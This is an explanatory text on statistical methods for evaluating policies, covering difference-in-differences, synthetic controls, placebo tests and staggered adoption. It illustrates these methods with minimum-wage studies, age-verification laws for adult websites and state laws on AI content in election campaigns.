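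A sample of 410 restaurants may be enough to measure the average change in each state. But the law applied to all of New Jersey and none of Pennsylvania, so the study compares only two changes, one for each state. If a recession hit Pennsylvania harder that year, it would have affected restaurants across the state, and surveying another thousand of them would not have separated the recession's effect from the law's.

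In 2007, the economists Stephen Donald and Kevin Lang explained why standard formulas can make results look far more certain than they are. The formulas treat each person or restaurant as separate evidence, even when the policy differs only between groups. Two places and two years produce four averages. A researcher needs all four to estimate the starting level, the original gap between the places, the change they shared and the effect of the policy, so none are left to estimate how much places vary by chance.

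Suppose a researcher surveys 5,000 people in each of two states, before and after one state passes a chatbot law, and about half say they use chatbots. From sampling alone, the difference-in-differences estimate has a *standard error* (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 1.4 percentage points, so an effect of 3 points would look significant. But if chatbot use in each state also varies independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the true standard error is about 6.2 points. A researcher who used the 1.4 figure would find a "significant" effect about 65% of the time even if the law did nothing. Surveying everyone in both states would reduce the standard error only to 6 points.

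Card and Krueger partly addressed this problem by also comparing restaurants within New Jersey. Those that already paid high wages had the same employment growth as the Pennsylvania restaurants, while those that had to raise wages added staff. A statewide boom should have helped both kinds, although it could have helped the low-wage ones more.

Poor measurement is a separate problem. *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* re-examined the case with payroll records from 230 restaurants. The standard deviation of employment changes was three times as large in Card and Krueger's telephone survey as in the payroll data. If the extra variation was random error, a telephone survey would need nine times as many restaurants to be equally precise. Better records can solve this problem, but the comparison still covers only two states.

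### What more places and years can do

If researchers measure the outcome perfectly but it still varies by 3 points a year in each place, a two-place, two-year comparison has a standard error of 3 × √4 = 6. An effect usually has to be about twice its standard error to stand out from chance, so this comparison could detect only effects near 12 points. With *n* comparison places, *y* earlier years and one year under the policy, the formula becomes:

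standard error = 3 × √((1 + 1/*n*) × (1 + 1/*y*))

| Comparison places | Earlier years | Standard error | Effect that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 24 | 1 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 24 | 8 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.0 | 6 |

Adding the first few comparison jurisdictions reduces the standard error a lot, but it never falls below 3 points. The treated jurisdiction has only one result under the policy, and that result has a standard deviation of 3 points, which more comparison jurisdictions can't reduce.

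Waiting longer reduces this variation. With four years under the policy, 24 comparison places and eight earlier years, the standard error would fall to about 1.9. But few AI outcomes have eight years of earlier data, and the calculation assumes that each year's luck is independent. In practice, a state that has an unusually bad year often has another the next year, so extra years usually add less information than independent years would.

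### Building a synthetic control

A simple average of 24 places gives a poor match as much weight as a good one. A synthetic control gives more weight to places that, in combination, resemble the treated place. Researchers build one as follows:

1. Choose the candidate comparison places, leaving out any that adopted a similar policy or felt the effects of this one.
2. Collect the outcome in every place for as many periods before the policy as possible.
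3. Find the weights that bring the weighted average closest to the treated place before the policy. No weight can be negative, and they must add up to 1.
4. Check the fit, and give up if the weighted average doesn't follow the treated place closely.
5. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the weighted average after the policy. The gap between the treated place and this average is the estimated effect.

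In this invented example, Place A adopts a policy in year 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place A | 20 | 23 | 26 | 34 |
| Place B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Place C | 30 | 34 | 38 | 42 |
| Half B, half C | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 |

An equal mix of B and C matches A exactly in the first three years, so the estimated effect is 34 − 29 = 5. Difference-in-differences would give 6 with B alone and 4 with C alone, because B was growing more slowly than A and C was growing faster.

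A good fit can still be an accident. With 50 candidates and only three earlier years, many mixtures would match A, and they could produce quite different estimates for year 4. The method can also fail for an extreme place. If A had always had the highest figure, no weighted average of the others could reach it.

### Placebo tests

To judge whether a gap is unusual, researchers run *placebo tests*. They pretend that each comparison place in turn adopted the policy, build a synthetic control for it and record the gap. The *p-value* is the share of all places, including the treated one, whose gap is at least as large as the treated place's. A small p-value means a gap of that size would be unusual if the policy had no effect.

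With one comparison place, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2, however large the measured effect. With 24, it is 1/25, or 4%. Researchers need at least 19 comparison places to reach the conventional threshold of 5%.

By this standard, the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban had very little data. Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 programmers, but in only three countries, so a placebo test across countries could not have produced a p-value below 1/3. Kreitmeir and Raschky's larger study covered four countries, so its minimum was 1/4. Researchers can add placebos by pretending that the ban began on other dates, but this helps only if those weeks were otherwise similar to the weeks around the real ban.

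A placebo test also assumes that the treated place's figures vary no more than the others'. Small states tend to have more variable figures, so a small treated state may have the largest gap just because it is small. Large placebo gaps in poorly matched places can instead hide a real effect. Researchers often deal with poor matches by dividing each place's gap after the policy by its typical gap beforehand.

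### Age checks on adult websites

US laws that require adult websites to check users' ages are a useful precedent for rules on chatbots and children. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and other states soon followed. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) uses Google search data to study how people responded. It compares searches for Pornhub, which obeyed the laws or left the state, with searches for XVideos, a Czech-based site that ignored them.

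The first analysis covered only Louisiana. For Pornhub searches, the synthetic Louisiana was 31% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma, 15% Maryland, 15% Illinois and 13% Delaware, plus small shares of five other states. For XVideos searches, Utah had the largest share, at 21%. A longer study would have had to drop Utah, since its own law took effect that May.

The table compares the Louisiana results with those for all the states studied, three months after each law took effect. Google scores searches from 0 to 100, where 100 is the busiest week.

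| Search term | Louisiana (points) | All states (points) | All states (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −35.4 | −33.8 | −51 |
| XVideos | +23.7 | +27.9 | +48 |
| VPN | +5.3 | +13.3 | +24 |
| "Porn" | −0.1 | +3.5 | +4 |

In placebo tests against the other 49 states and Washington, DC, Louisiana ranked first or second for the first three terms, giving p-values of about 2% or 4%. But its average rise in VPN searches was not significant under two other methods, perhaps because a sharp initial spike soon faded.

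Pornhub's 51% fall in searches outweighs XVideos's 48% rise because Pornhub originally had about three times as many searches. If XVideos started with 100 searches and Pornhub with 300, the laws cut Pornhub's by 153 and added 48 to XVideos's. That is a net fall of 105, or about a quarter of the original 400. The two sites make up only about 40% of the market, though, and other sites may have gained some of the missing searches.

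Pornhub stayed in Louisiana, which let people prove that they were over 18 without revealing their identity. According to Lang and colleagues, it left every other state with an age-check law except Georgia. The all-state figures therefore mainly measure how people respond when a large site blocks them, rather than how they respond to age checks. The blocking could also explain the larger rise in VPN searches.

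The timing is strong evidence that the laws caused the fall in searches for Pornhub. In Texas, where a court had put the law on hold, searches dropped only after the law took effect and Pornhub left. The size of the fall is less certain, because Google may have counted some VPN users' searches in other states.

Lang and colleagues published a plan in advance but departed from it in several ways, including dropping search terms such as "Tor" and abandoning a placebo analysis because the number of combinations became unmanageable. They also repeated their analysis with different reasonable choices, which gave 3,200 estimates. The direction matched their prediction in at least 98% of cases for Pornhub, XVideos and "porn", and in 81% for VPNs. All the exceptions came from counting a law from the day it passed instead of the day it took effect. This consistency is reassuring about their choices,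 but the estimates reuse the same few years of data from the same states, so they are far from 3,200 independent tests. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), has the same main results.

The biggest gap is that Google's search data doesn't show users' ages. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, argues that the laws may restrict adults more than minors because minors are especially good at using VPNs. That is plausible, but the data can't test it without ages.

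Later adopters will be harder to study. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with active laws in January 2026. The next state to adopt one would have 24 states without a law for comparison, about half as many as Louisiana had.

### Pairs of border counties

Comparing places exposed to the same shocks also reduces chance variation. Card and Krueger used restaurants in eastern Pennsylvania for comparison because economic shocks there were likely to affect New Jersey too, as the textbook chapter *Difference in Differences* explains. Researchers can do the same with pairs of neighbouring counties on either side of a state border.

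Suppose the yearly variation of 3 points has two independent sources, regional events with a standard deviation of 2.4 points and state-specific events with a standard deviation of 1.8 points (2.4² + 1.8² = 3²). Neighbouring counties in different states share the regional events, so subtracting one county's result from the other's removes them. The standard error of a two-year comparison then falls from 6 points to 3.6, almost as low as in a comparison that uses 24 distant places and eight earlier years.

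Adding more pairs along the same border averages out local events, but it can't bring the standard error below 3.6. If New Jersey changes its taxes in the same year, the change affects every New Jersey county. Twenty county pairs on one border are therefore much weaker evidence than 20 pairs on different borders.

Spillovers are likely to be worst at a border, since people can work or shop on the other side. Comparing jurisdictions across a border would work better for local restrictions on data centres than for chatbot rules, because researchers can see where a company builds. Even then, the comparison would count a developer that moved across the border twice, as a loss on one side and a gain on the other.

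### When states adopt a law at different times

States rarely pass similar laws at the same time. This *staggered adoption* gives researchers more before-and-after comparisons. A common way to analyze them is a regression with *fixed effects* for each state and year, which remove stable differences between states and changes that affect all states equally. This method can get even the direction of the effect wrong, because it can use states that already have the law as comparisons for states that adopt it later.

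Suppose a law reduces harmful chatbot replies by 2 per 10,000 in its first year and by 6 in its second, compared with having no law. State A adopts it in 2027 and State B in 2028, and nothing else changes.

| | Effect in 2027 | Effect in 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | −2 | −6 | −4 |
| State B | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| State C (no law) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing B with A between 2027 and 2028 gives −2 − (−4) = +2, so the law seems to increase harmful replies, although it reduced them in both states. Comparing B with C gives the correct answer, −2.

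Economists call comparisons with places that already have the policy *forbidden comparisons*. They do not bias the estimate if a law has its full effect immediately and the effect then stays the same. AI laws may not work like that, especially if enforcement starts slowly. *What's trending in difference-in-differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) reviews recent work on this and related problems. The usual solution is to compare new adopters only with states that have not adopted the law by then. This leaves fewer comparison states as the law spreads.

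### AI content in election campaigns

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, released November 2026) shows how quickly a large dataset can shrink. The researchers assembled data on 12,977 candidates for US office from 2023 to 2025. By the end of that period, 26 states had laws on AI content in elections. The researchers ran detection software on the campaign websites, emails and X posts they could find, and scored each candidate's use of AI from 0 (none) to 1 (everything).

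They then used state and year fixed effects to estimate whether candidates used less AI once their state's law was in force. This analysis covered about 7,200 candidates because the rest had no usable content. Only 14 states went from having no law to having one between the elections studied, so the estimate depends on those 14.

| Candidates | Difference under a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
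| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to +0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to +0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to +0.081 |

According to the abstract, candidates in states with these laws do not produce measurably less AI content. That is true of all candidates together, but the paper also reports a significant reduction among federal candidates. Both findings can hold because about 86% of the sample ran for state office, where the difference was not significant.

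The laws could have prevented a large share of AI content even though the study found no measurable reduction. The average score in races for Congress and state legislatures was only about 0.06 in 2024, and the confidence interval for all candidates includes a fall as large as 0.059.

The federal result is less reliable than its confidence interval suggests. The dataset lists 938 federal candidates for 2024 but only 18 for 2023 and 2025 combined, all in special elections. With state fixed effects, a state whose federal candidates all ran on the same day contributes nothing to the estimate of the law's effect. The result must therefore depend on very few states, which often makes standard errors too small. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the laws changed candidates' behaviour.

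Another of their analyses points in the opposite direction, with about 6% more AI content among candidates under disclosure laws and 15% more under prohibitions. That model relies more on differences between states, so its estimates may partly reflect that states where campaigns used more AI were more likely to pass laws. The fixed-effects model avoids this problem but allows forbidden comparisons, because the 14 states adopted their laws at different times.

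The choice of outcome is a more basic problem. Most of the laws target "materially deceptive" content, such as a fake recording of an opponent, but the study measures all detectable AI content, including a policy page drafted with a chatbot. If one AI item in 100 were deceptive, a law that eliminated every deceptive item would reduce the measured total by only 1%. The study also left out video, where some of the most convincing fakes may appear.

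Of the 26 states, 24 require a label instead of banning the content, so a candidate can comply without using any less AI. Labels would therefore be a better outcome to measure than AI use. The researchers found no labels on 505 X posts with images that the software had flagged as AI-made, but they did not judge whether any were deceptive enough to need one. A better test would be to collect videos and images that clearly fall under the laws and compare how many carry labels before and after each law takes effect.

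### Estimating the effect in one state

A governor usually wants to know what a law did in one state, not its average effect across states. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (Austin, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate each state's effect separately before averaging. This is particularly useful when states adopt different versions of a policy in the same year. But the parallel-trends assumption must then hold for each state, because one state's upward drift can no longer cancel out another's downward drift as it can in an average.

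One study estimated the effects of minimum-wage increases in 13 states between 2004 and 2007. On average, the increases reduced teenage employment by about 5%, a statistically significant result. The estimates for individual states ranged from a fall of about 10% in Michigan to a rise of nearly 2% in Montana. Only the Illinois and Wisconsin estimates were significant on their own, and Michigan's, the largest, had a p-value of 0.31.

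To calculate p-values, Austin and colleagues extended the placebo idea to staggered adoption. They reassigned the adoption dates among the states in every possible way, or in a large random sample of ways, and checked how often the result was at least as large as the real one. There may be few possible reassignments. If one of eight states adopts early and another adopts late, there are 56 possible arrangements (8 × 7). The state of interest is an adopter in only 14 of them, so its p-value can't fall below 1/14 without further statistical assumptions.

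They also tested the method on imaginary laws, where any effect it found had to be a false alarm. A test with a 5% threshold should give false alarms 5% of the time, and reassigning the dates came close to this for average effects. A common alternative, the *jackknife*, estimates uncertainty by leaving out one state at a time. With 40 states and only one adopting the law at each of two dates, it gave false alarms about 17% of the time. The rate fell to about 6% with ten adopters at each date but rose to 13% when only two states were left for comparison.

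Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026) calculate in *State policy heterogeneity analyses* that even if 25 states adopted a policy at random and 25 did not, a standard comparison could reliably detect only effects larger than 0.8 standard deviations. Grouping different laws together to get more treated states makes the result harder to interpret. For example, if stricter laws work better and are more common in rich states, the grouped result can make it look as if the same law works better in rich states.

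They propose reporting a range for each state instead. The researcher makes a difference-in-differences estimate, then checks how badly the same method would have predicted changes in earlier years, when there was no policy:

range = estimate ± *Z* × typical earlier error

Here *Z* is how large the error might be this time, as a multiple of its usual size. If a law appears to reduce harmful replies by 10 per 10,000 and earlier predictions were typically wrong by 4, a *Z* of 1 gives a reduction of between 6 and 14. The range reaches zero when *Z* is 2.5. A reader who doubts that the error could be that large can conclude that the law helped, but someone who knows of an unusual event that year may not.

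The range depends on the choice of *Z*, which past data can guide but not determine, so Rubinstein and colleagues don't claim that it has a 95% chance of containing the true effect. They recommend a larger *Z* when predicting what a law would do in a state that has not adopted it, because that state's past shows only how it behaves without the law.

The method also needs a record of earlier errors. For a law that starts in January 2027, an outcome first measured in 2024 gives only two earlier year-to-year changes to check, from 2024 to 2025 and from 2025 to 2026. Monthly data would give more, but neighbouring months tend to have similar errors, so 36 monthly observations provide much less information than 36 yearly ones.
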